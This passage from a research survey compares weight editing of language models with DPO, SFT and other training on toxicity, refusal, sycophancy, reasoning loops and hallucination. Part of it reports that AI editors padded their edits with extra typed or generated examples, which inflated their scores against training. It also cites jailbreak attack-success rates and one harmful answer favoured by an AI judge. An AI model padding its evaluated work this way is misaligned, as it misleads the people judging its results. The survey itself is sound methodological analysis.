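| Pairs | After DPO | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 |
| 500, with 20% mislabelled | 44.6 | 26.7 |
| 500, with half mislabelled | 51.4 | 28.2 |

Mislabelled pairs hardly affect the edit because the decomposition depends on the differences d only through the sum of d dᵀ. Swapping the labels of a pair turns d into −d, which leaves d dᵀ unchanged. DPO instead averages the pairs, so mislabelled ones cancel correct ones.

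The drawback of this robustness is that the edit barely uses the labels. If every label were wrong, it would delete almost the same directions. The labels also determine μ, but the toxic and harmless averages point in nearly the same direction. This is fine for toxicity, where one text has something the other lacks and the goal is to remove it. It would not work for a behaviour the model has to gain. With DPO, by contrast, a developer can train the opposite behaviour by reversing the labels.

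The DPO results may also understate what DPO can do. Even with 2,000 pairs, it only reduced toxicity to 36.4. In an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, DPO cut the same model's toxicity by 54%, while the edit cut it by 44% in this one. Both studies used Lee and colleagues' dataset of 24,576 pairs, but their baseline toxicity scores differed slightly, so this comparison is rough. Still, a well-trained DPO model could be less toxic than the edited one. DPO also left perplexity almost unchanged, and the study doesn't compare the two methods at equal perplexity.

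On four larger models, with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the edit changed the average score on seven capability tests by less than one point. Uppaal and colleagues also tried a broader set of preferences, 500 pairs about helpful and harmless behaviour. An AI judge preferred the edited Mistral 7B to the original 78.2% of the time, and the DPO version to the original 74.1% of the time. The judge's standard seems to have been low, since it preferred an answer in which the edited model told a would-be phisher "You can't" and then added that the attempt would probably succeed.

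### Refusal, truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit, which turns steering vectors into edits of attention heads and neurons, on a wider range of behaviours. They measured refusal by how often a model refused harmful requests in two tests designed to get past its safeguards. Truthfulness was again the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer, and utility was the average score on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

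| Model and target | Target score, before → after | Utility, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, refusal | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusal | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | 40.3 → 53.1 | 65.8 → 62.7 |

The loss of utility varies widely between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images, lost almost none. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat lost nearly a third, and its score on school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Ordinary steering raised that model's refusal rate only to 78.9% but kept its utility at 48.1%, a tradeoff many developers would probably prefer.

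A higher refusal rate is of little use if the model also refuses harmless requests. On about 1,000 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, the edit raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 60.1% to 66.4%. With steering that caused about as many mistaken refusals (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 88.2% after the edit, so the edit was much more selective.

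At matched utility, Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by an average of 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. Its advantage over a method that steers individual activations was smaller. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, that method reached a refusal rate of 77.2% with 30.2% utility, so neither approach was better on both measures. AlphaEdit left refusal at 50.3% and truthfulness at 39.9%, both almost unchanged.

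Shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard questions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking normally used about 6,700 tokens per problem on MATH-500. The edit cut this to 4,136, and the model still got 92.2% right. But it scored only 44.4% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, compared with 67.5% under a variant of the edit that left solutions nearly as long as before. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores would have missed most of this loss in accuracy.

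The behaviours also depended on different components. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, which for refusal were mostly in the later layers. For Gemma 2 2B, most of the truthfulness edits weakened heads instead of strengthening them. Shortening the reasoning required changes to many MLP neurons across the network. To check this, Sun and colleagues edited heads and neurons separately. Editing only heads did almost as well on refusal as the best combined edit but barely shortened the reasoning, and editing only neurons did the reverse. These experiments show where this kind of edit works, but training could change the same behaviours through other components, as DPO does when it spreads small changes over many layers.

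The comparison with training is much less convincing. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples of the desired behaviour, such as refusals or short solutions. Full SFT made the models refuse more harmful requests, but they also began refusing harmless ones, and their utility often collapsed. Full SFT also improved truthfulness a little, at some loss of utility, and shortened reasoning about as well as steering did. Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect.

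There is reason to doubt that these training runs show what training can do. The steering vectors came from examples with and without the desired behaviour, while the training sets were small and contained only examples with it. A model trained only on refusals is unlikely to keep answering questions, and an ordinary safety dataset would mix refusals with helpful answers. The study also did not test DPO or reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to shape such behaviour. Hennara and colleagues themselves cite earlier research in which fine-tuning often beat steering.

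### Learning a task from sixteen examples

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, made a comparison that was fairer to training. They used six simple tasks: finding antonyms, naming capitals, forming the past tense, translating English words into French, doubling a number and adding 7 to it. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, averages 89.3% on these tasks with 16 examples in its prompt. Without examples it scores almost zero, usually because it copies the input. They aimed to change its weights so that it could do each task without examples.

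Four AI models made the edits. They could run Qwen 50 times but could not calculate gradients. The researchers also trained Qwen on the same 16 examples using four methods, with another 30 examples for choosing settings such as the learning rate. One method, context distillation, trains the model to make the same predictions without examples in its prompt as it makes with them. Each method had up to 18 runs, one for each task with each of three sets of examples.

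| Method | Finished runs | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 8,512 |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 4.4 million |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 374,080 |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 545,664 |
| Training all weights | 18 of 18 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 494 million |
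| LoRA | 18 of 18 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 22 million |
| Context distillation | 18 of 18 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 494 million |
| Training a rank-one update | 18 of 18 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 4.4 million |

The finished edits were about as accurate as the trained models, and none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But an AI editor can run out of turns before it finishes, which doesn't happen with training. When unfinished runs are included and scored as they stood, Opus is less accurate than every training method. Gemini needed a limit of 150 turns because it had finished only one of six runs when the limit was 80.

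A trained rank-one update worked well here with only 16 examples. This suggests that the earlier LoRA runs in Sun and colleagues' experiment may have failed for lack of tuning, although the tasks here are easier than refusal.

The editors also already knew what an antonym is, an advantage that the table doesn't show. In about half of the runs that the researchers checked, the editors typed extra examples into their code, always with correct answers. Some of these examples were also in the hidden test, which the editors never saw. Astra typed none, but for adding 7 it generated every number from 0 to 999 and computed the answers. When training could also use the typed examples, except those in the test, LoRA rose to 90.7% and the other two methods tested rose to 88.2% and 89.1%.

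Skianis and Likas then allowed three of the editors to use only the 16 examples. Across the three sets of examples, Gemini dropped to 85.8% and Astra to 81.0%, compared with 86.5–88.2% for training. Astra's accuracy at adding 7 fell from 100% to 55.1%. Fable, tested on one set, reached 79.5%, while training on that set reached 85.5–87.5%. Much of the editors' success therefore came from their knowledge of the tasks. Gemini did about as well when it had the inputs without the answers, because it could work out the answers itself. This saves the work of labelling, but the same AI model could just as easily write labelled examples for SFT.

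At 7 billion parameters, the edits scored higher on average than the trained updates, but most of the lead comes from tasks that depend on spelling. On a partly new set of tasks, Gemini's six finished edits to Qwen2.5-7B averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for a trained rank-one update. To count the letters in a word, Gemini worked out the length of every token in the vocabulary, wrote the lengths into the model's input vectors and used an attention head to add them up. This edit got every test word right, compared with 52.8% for LoRA, but it changed 7.06 billion weights. On antonyms, Roman numerals and film-review sentiment, the edits averaged 95.8% and LoRA 94.2%. A developer who knows the rule for counting letters could also use it to generate thousands of training examples, so a comparison limited to 16 examples favours the edit.

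Larger edits could also seriously damage the model. After one edit, the 14-billion-parameter version identified the last letter of a word 99% of the time, but its perplexity rose from 4.8 to more than 10,000.

The most common kind of edit explains another weakness. In most runs, the editors calculated a steering vector v by subtracting Qwen's activations without examples from its activations with them. In the sparsest edits, they stored v in an MLP neuron that responds to the end of the prompt. The editors set both of the neuron's reading vectors to αk, where k is a direction for which k · x ≈ 1 at the end of a test prompt. They then set the neuron's value vector to v/(α φ(α)), so it writes

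φ(α k · x) (α k · x) v/(α φ(α))

This equals v when k · x = 1 and is close to zero when k · x is close to zero. Ordinary text hardly activates the neuron, but other tasks do, because k mostly detects the format of the prompt, which in these tests was "Input:" followed by "Output:". In the edits that worked this way, the main neuron's median activation was 6.1 on the task it was written for, 4.0 on the five other tasks, and 0.00 on ordinary text.

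When the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%. The trained rank-one update scored 48%, LoRA 60%, and the original model with examples in its prompt 89%. Astra's edits did as badly at first. After the researchers told it that they would test four wordings, including this one, its new edits scored 85% on the question-and-answer wording, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five other wordings that the researchers had not mentioned, these edits scored 21% and the trained models 17–30%. Training on one prompt format is fragile too, but SFT in a real pipeline uses far more varied prompts.

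### Training a tiny change to stop loops

Syed compared the small trained changes to Qwen3.5-0.8B with Astra's edit, which targets the same loops. To make the training data, Syed had the model answer problems from a mathematics training set with thinking mode off. Syed kept 7,111 correct answers and rewrote each one as a block of thinking followed by a final answer.

Training 1,398 weights on 50 examples raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 39.6%, and training them on 500 examples raised it to 44.2%, compared with 42.9% for all 7,111 examples. These runs took between two and seven minutes on one GPU. Changing few weights isn't an advantage unique to editing, since Astra's edit changed about 94 times as many weights as these runs did.

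Which repair is better depends on how many tokens the model may generate. Syed also tested both repairs with the settings from the MIT experiment, counting unfinished answers as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained model scored 39.5% and the model with Astra's edit scored 6.7%. With a limit of 32,768, the trained model scored 45.7% and the edited model 52.1%. At the higher limit, the trained model finished 87.6% of its answers and got 52.2% of those right. The edited model finished 67.8% and got 76.8% of those right, perhaps partly because it tended to finish the easier problems. The edited model's answers averaged about 22,000 tokens, more than three times as many as the trained model's.

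The trained repair carried over to other mathematics but apparently not to programming. A version with 139,750 trainable weights raised the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 13.6% to 56.1%, about the same as the original model with thinking off. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 23.8%, compared with 27.4% for the original. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that drop could be due to chance.

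### Comparing the costs

| Study | Data for the edit | Data for training | Cost of the edit | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | 500 pairs | 500 pairs | 16 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Skianis and Likas, 0.5B model | 16 examples and the editor's knowledge | 16 examples, and 30 to choose settings | $1–7 and 9–107 minutes per run, on average | At most 120 steps for each setting |
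| Syed | Practice problems and texts Astra wrote | 50–7,111 of the model's own answers | About 10 hours | 2–9 minutes |

Applying a formula takes little compute, but an AI editor can take much longer than a short training run. Syed's whole project cost about $49 in computing, including failed and unrelated runs. Generating the full set of training answers took nearly an hour of GPU time, though 50 examples would need much less. For small models, a formula saves only three minutes over DPO, and few developers would give up DPO for that. Memory matters more as models grow. Skianis and Likas didn't train all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model because doing so would have needed about 120 gigabytes of memory.

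Human effort is harder to compare. Both methods need somebody to define the behaviour, collect examples and decide how to measure side effects. ProFS also needs somebody to choose the right layers, since editing layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 medium instead of 15 to 24 raised toxicity to 74.6. Steer2Edit needs a search over many settings, which Sun and colleagues say takes minutes per model. An AI editor can do much of this work by itself, as Astra did when it diagnosed the loops. Syed had to think of training on answers written with thinking mode off, but anyone can now reuse the idea.

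### Which stages could an edit replace?

Uppaal and colleagues make the best case for replacing a training run. Their edit could replace a small DPO run when a developer wants to remove one well-defined trait and has only a few hundred preference pairs, or unreliable labels. A full preference stage also has to teach the model which of two acceptable answers is better on thousands of subjects. The test with 500 general preference pairs is too small to show that an edit can do that.

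Sun and colleagues' results don't show that an edit can replace a training stage, because they edited models that had already been through SFT and preference training. Steer2Edit could replace inference-time steering, and perhaps a short extra round of safety training, but that would need to be tested against DPO or SFT with both kinds of example.

Skianis and Likas show that an edit can replace SFT on a handful of examples when the prompt format is fixed and the model can already do the task with examples in its prompt. Their edits failed after a simple change of wording, whereas general instruction tuning has to work for requests that nobody anticipated.

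A short SFT run and an edit can each fix the thinking loops, and the SFT run is faster. Astra's edit is worth considering when long answers are acceptable. None of these studies compares an edit with reinforcement learning or with distillation from a stronger teacher, the stages that developers now rely on for much of a model's reasoning and agent skills.

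## Where could edits be combined with training?

Developers can edit a model's weights directly before a training run, to give it a better starting point, or afterwards, to fix problems with the result. They can also use what researchers know about the model's components to limit which weights the run changes or what the model has to learn.

### Before training: reusing an earlier weight change

A new version of a base model normally has to go through post-training from the beginning. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, reused the old version's post-training instead. They took the difference between the old model's weights before and after post-training, and added it to the new base model:

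θ_new + (θ′_old − θ_old)

This method adds a task vector to a model it wasn't made for. It should work if post-training would have changed both base models in roughly the same way. Lin and colleagues tried it on two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose post-trained models have "Instruct" in their names.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
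| Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Without any new training, the base model became much better at school mathematics and at following instructions. But all its scores except IFEval were within 1.5 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct's. It gained the benefits of the old post-training but missed most of Meta's later improvements, particularly in harder mathematics. Consistent with this, adding the 3.1 difference to the Llama 3.0 base raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7, far above the 28.8 of Llama 3.0 Instruct.

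Transfer may be most useful to people who have adapted a model for their own purposes and don't want to repeat the work on a new version. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, then added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 Instruct's score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, probably because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

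To find out what further training adds, they treated five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B as successive versions. They fine-tuned each one on 220,000 mathematics examples and transferred the differences between them. These are GSM8K scores for the last checkpoint:

| Source of the difference | After transfer | After transfer and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 65.5 | 75.5 |
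| Checkpoint 1 (earliest) | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Transferring the difference from checkpoint 4 worked as well as fine-tuning, without any further training. Transferring the differences from the two earliest checkpoints severely degraded the model, but fine-tuning it afterward restored its performance and raised it above that of the model fine-tuned directly. In all 20 combinations of source and target, transfer followed by fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone, by 0.5 to 6.9 points.

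Some of this advantage may come from extra training. The transferred difference comes from about one pass through the same 220,000 examples, so fine-tuning after a transfer amounts to a second pass. A fairer comparison would give the direct run twice as many steps. Whatever the cause, a developer who has already done the earlier run still saves training. The benefit didn't clearly extend to other tests. On three that the fine-tuning data didn't target, one model with a transfer scored 2.0 points higher, 2.1 lower and 0.3 higher than the model without one.

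The two versions have to be close for a transfer to work. Song and Zheng describe this condition as linear mode connectivity, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Transfers mostly failed between the first three OLMo checkpoints, which come from general pre-training, and the last two, which come from a later stage on selected data. The matrices also have to match in shape. When the models differ in depth, *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which presents another transfer method, suggests removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last layer of the shallower one.

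All of these changes apply to the whole model rather than to selected components. The experiments show that changing weights directly can give training a head start, but the change itself came from an earlier training run. The closest thing to a component-level edit before training is the drafting module for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which NVIDIA's engineers reworked by hand and then trained.

### During training: choosing which heads to change

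Ordinary SFT can change every weight, including many that have nothing to do with the behaviour a developer wants to fix. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads behind the behaviour, then trained only those. This method, which they call supervised pinpoint tuning, is a form of localised fine-tuning.

They targeted sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users rather than tell the truth. After a model answered a question, they told it, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B-Chat apologised almost every time and gave up 81% of its correct answers.

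They found the responsible heads by path patching:

1. Run the model on the challenge and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again on a friendly version, such as "I do think that is true, are you sure?", and record the outputs again.
3. Return to the challenge, replace one head's output with its output from the friendly version, and keep the recorded outputs of all the other heads.
4. Measure how much the preference for "Apologies" over "Yes" changes.

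The preference for apologising is F = y(apology) / [y(apology) + y(standing firm)], where y is the model's normalised score for each reply. A head's importance is the relative change in F. The strongest head in Llama-2-13B-Chat lowered F by 5.1%, and only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. Switching off the leading heads one by one cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

Chen and colleagues then trained the top 64 heads on conversations in which the model defends right answers and corrects wrong ones. SFT on all the weights used the same data. In the table, "stands firm" is the share of challenges after which the model doesn't apologise, and "stays correct" is the share of correct answers it keeps.

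| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Stands firm | Stays correct | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| SFT, all weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| SFT, 64 chosen heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| SFT, 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | – |
| LoRA | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |
| LoRA on the chosen heads | 86.3 | 86.2 | 36.9 |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy slightly more than full SFT did and avoided the loss in mathematics. The pattern was similar for the other three models. Full SFT cut Llama-2-70B-Chat's score on the programming test HumanEval from 37.8% to 8.9%, while pinpoint tuning left it at 36.6%.

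The other rows make the diagnosis look less important. Training 64 random heads achieved more than four fifths of the improvement on both measures of sycophancy, although the results varied a lot between draws. Ordinary LoRA preserved mathematical ability just as well without choosing heads, so most of the protection probably comes from restricting the weight change in some way. Choosing the right heads added about 12 points over random ones, and combining that choice with LoRA gave the best result for standing firm. The comparison with full SFT also isn't quite even, because pinpoint tuning ran for 240 steps and full SFT for 120.

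The improvement didn't carry over well to other kinds of sycophancy. On opinion questions where the user first states a view, Llama-2-13B-Chat agreed with the user 83.5% of the time before training, 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after full SFT.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with Google's Gemma 2 models, where pinpoint tuning moved none of these opinion tests by more than 1.5 points. This may be partly due to their training data, which they generated with a Llama model, so the "correct" first answers weren't Gemma's own. They also tried training about 3% of the MLP neurons, selected with a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe. In the 2-billion-parameter model, agreement with the user fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The 50% scores are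 hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the questions and guessed would score about the same.

The effect of pinpoint tuning can depend on the wording of the prompt. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used true-or-false questions to train 32 heads of SmolLM3-3B. With the prompt used in training, the share of answers that changed when the user stated a view fell by 21 points to 3%, and accuracy under that pressure rose by 19 points. With a prompt that also asked for a predicted percentage, accuracy was 12 points lower than the original model's when the user stated a view, and 15 points lower when the user didn't. SFT that wasn't restricted to selected heads used the same amount of compute and improved accuracy under both prompts. Each method was run only once, but a developer who plans to train a few heads should vary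 the prompts.

### During training: supplying the unwanted direction

Training data can teach a model things the developer wants it to learn along with things it shouldn't. Preventative steering, a method from Anthropic's work on persona vectors, is meant to separate the two. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, software can extract one from just a written description of the trait.

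The method looks backwards at first. To stop a model from picking up a trait, the developer adds the vector for that trait to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning:

h ← h + εv

and removes it when training ends. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change to produce it.

A toy example shows what should happen. Let a be the amount of the trait direction that the model produces by itself, and suppose the training examples fit best when the total is 1. The loss is then

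½(a + ε − 1)²

and training moves a towards 1 − ε. Without steering, the model ends at a = 1 and has learned the trait. With ε = 1 it ends at 0 and has learned nothing. With ε = 2 it ends at −1, so training has pushed it away from the trait.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) observed this reversal in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice and measured whether the gradient at one layer pushed activations towards or away from an "evil" vector. Ordinary training pushed them towards it, while training with ε = 2 pushed them away. As the toy example predicts, preventative steering could also weaken a trait the model already had. In a model that had already learned to be malicious, further training with the vector left the trait 61 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than further training without it.

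But the reversal explains only part of the effect. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along the vector, preventative steering weakened but still worked.

Preventative steering depends on using the right vector. After ordinary training on the most malicious data, the model scored 91.7 for evil, compared with 33.3 after preventative steering with the evil vector. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. On milder data, the evil vector cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

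Preventative steering can also block harmless things that the model should learn from the same examples. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters. After ordinary training, 99% of the model's writing was in capitals, but with steering at ε = 2 only 51% was. At ε = 3 and above, steering blocked nearly all of the evil trait and the capitals as well. No single strength is right for every case. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried coefficients of 1 and 5 across nine set-ups and had more success with 5.

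Teaching a model new facts is a more realistic use. A fact the model has never seen looks much like an invention, so training on many of them may teach it to make things up. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each worded in 20 ways. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then brought hallucination back to its original level in two ways. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and damaged its general knowledge. Adding the vector during training kept accuracy at 79% and left general knowledge intact.

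This is a direct test of the combination, and preventative steering clearly beat steering after training. It still scored 14 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, a loss that a developer who mainly wants to teach facts might not accept.

Testing general knowledge is also a narrow check for side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations and increased the steering coefficient from 0 to 3. The share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Yet the models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases. The vector changed refusal much more than the trait it was meant to control, while scores on MMLU, which tests general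 knowledge, hardly changed.

Other side effects were unwelcome. With sycophancy data and the sycophancy vector, the success rate of attacks on the Llama model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance with unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, whereas the experiment with new facts steered all of them, which could explain why the hallucinations were so much harder to suppress.

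Preventative steering provides a way to mark part of the data as not to be learned, which training normally lacks. A temporary weight edit could in principle do the same, because its average effect is a constant vector like εv. But these experiments all added the vector to the activations.

### After training: repairing a side effect

Post-training can leave a model with a specific weakness, and an edit can target it without another training run. *ThinkEdit* removes a "short reasoning" direction from a few attention heads in reasoning models that stop thinking too soon. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that are easily distracted. When a mathematics problem includes an irrelevant detail, these models often try to use it, or keep reconsidering it until they lose track of the problem.

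Fu and colleagues collected about 20 problems that a model could solve only without the irrelevant detail. They calculated two directions from these pairs:

- For the first direction, they fed the model the same written reasoning after each version of the problem. They found the tokens where its predictions differed most between the versions and averaged the differences in its activations there. This captures the immediate effect of the irrelevant detail.
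- For the second, they let the model write its own reasoning for each version, averaged the activations over each whole response and subtracted. This captures broader changes, such as repeated doubt.

Their component-level edit deletes these directions from output weights, as ProFS did for toxicity. The edit is broad, removing the first direction from a quarter of the MLP neurons that wrote along it and the second from every attention head that wrote along it.

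These are average accuracies over five reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Original problems | With irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.2 | 53.7 |
| Budget forcing | 65.3 | 62.4 |
| SEAL, a method for reducing overthinking | 67.8 | 62.7 |
| SWEET | 67.2 | 65.5 |

The edit almost closed the gap between the two kinds of problem. However, cutting the reasoning short with budget forcing achieved about three quarters of the edit's gain on distracting problems. Much of the damage from irrelevant details evidently came from the models never finishing, as with the thinking loops.

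There is evidence that removing the first direction also made the model use the irrelevant detail less. An AI judge compared pairs of responses from before and after the removal, and found less use of the detail in 52% of pairs and more in 4%. The share of responses that repeated the detail's wording fell by 78%. Removing the second direction alone barely changed that share, but it shortened the reasoning on ordinary problems too.

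Some scores fell, which the average doesn't show. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 73.5% to 71.3% on the original problems. Fu and colleagues tested only mathematics and one type of distraction, which they had also used to calculate the edit. They didn't train a model on distracting problems for comparison, so it is unclear whether a short SFT run would have worked better.

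When adapted to the same problem, *ThinkEdit* left DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on distracting problems at 66.4% and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's from 46.1% to 53.6%. SWEET reached 75.7% and 61.5%, respectively. These results don't measure how well *ThinkEdit* repairs overly short reasoning, because the adapted version used directions for a different fault.

A developer can also calculate a repair from two short training runs, one on examples of the behaviour and one on examples of its opposite. This is contrastive weight arithmetic. Suppose the two runs change the weights by

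τ₊ = s + b and τ₋ = s − b

where s is what both runs teach, such as the format of the examples, and b is the behaviour itself. Subtracting gives τ₊ − τ₋ = 2b, and the developer adds some multiple of this to the finished model. It is the same idea as a steering vector, applied to weights instead of activations. In practice the shared part won't cancel exactly, and the correction changes the whole model unless someone restricts it. The developer also has to pay for two training runs, although they can be small.

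The main advantage of adding these repairs to training is convenience. SWEET needed about 20 pairs of problems and a set of calibration problems, and it did not change the training pipeline. But because the fault stays in the pipeline, the next version of the model will probably have it too, and further training may undo the repair.

### Using an edit to find what training got wrong

An edit could therefore be more useful as a diagnosis than as a permanent repair. Sun and colleagues already treat steering vectors as diagnostic signals of how a behaviour is spread across heads and neurons. But a developer who wants to fix the next training run needs to know which data or reward to change, and a list of components doesn't directly show that.

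The change an edit had to make is often more informative. Claude Opus 5.5's edit for English documents mainly corrected the first token, which points to the format of the training examples rather than trouble with reading. Astra's edit against thinking loops mostly helped the small model finish, which suggests training on examples that reach an answer, as Syed's do.

SWEET's first direction gives a similar clue. Fu and colleagues found that in most of the five models, it makes words such as "given", "mention" and "additionally" more likely. In the 32-billion-parameter model, one of the top words was the Chinese for "unrelated". An obvious next step would be to add problems with irrelevant details to the SFT data, or to the prompts for reinforcement learning, where a program can check the answer.

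In their safety audit of preventative steering, Tang and colleagues found that, before any steering, attacks succeeded 61–91% of the time on models trained on the hallucination data, compared with 8–48% on models trained on the sycophancy data. They think the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that the steering vector was largely reversing that effect. A developer who saw the same pattern could filter out those examples instead of steering to counteract them.

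A successful edit can also suggest the wrong cause, because it may work by compensating for a fault elsewhere. Training random heads reduced sycophancy nearly as well as training the chosen ones, and agents stopped the same loops by editing several different parts of the network.

A developer could test the diagnosis by correcting the suspected data and retraining the model. If the fault disappears and the old edit no longer helps, the diagnosis was probably right. None of these studies completed all these steps, so using edits to correct a training pipeline is still a proposal.

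## How reliable and durable are edits?

An edit can succeed on the test its developer chose and still fail in use. It may raise a score without improving the answers, damage earlier edits or disappear in the next training run. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in edits to single facts, using methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but several of the lessons also apply to edits that change behaviour.

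### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layers with causal tracing, their test of adding noise to a subject's name and then restoring parts of the computation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing is a good guide for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and calculated two numbers for each fact and layer:

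tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The tracing effect uses the probability of the true answer, and the rewrite score uses the probability of the false answer that the edit is meant to insert. Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring the outputs around one layer raises it to 0.5. The tracing effect at that layer is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If an edit to the same layer raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, the rewrite score is 0.97/0.98 ≈ 0.99.

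Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

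In tests by Hase and colleagues, ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But they also tried harder tasks, such as erasing a fact, and other methods, including fine-tuning only one or five layers, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Tracing is therefore no more reliable for choosing which layers to fine-tune than for choosing which to edit. They suggest that a change in one layer can override what the others contribute, so a fact can be rewritten far from where the model normally recalls it.

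Tracing may not even give a stable answer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. These figures compare layers rather than individual facts, so even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that the parts of a model most relevant to a task were harder to edit than the rest, and that editing was most effective with the whole model available.

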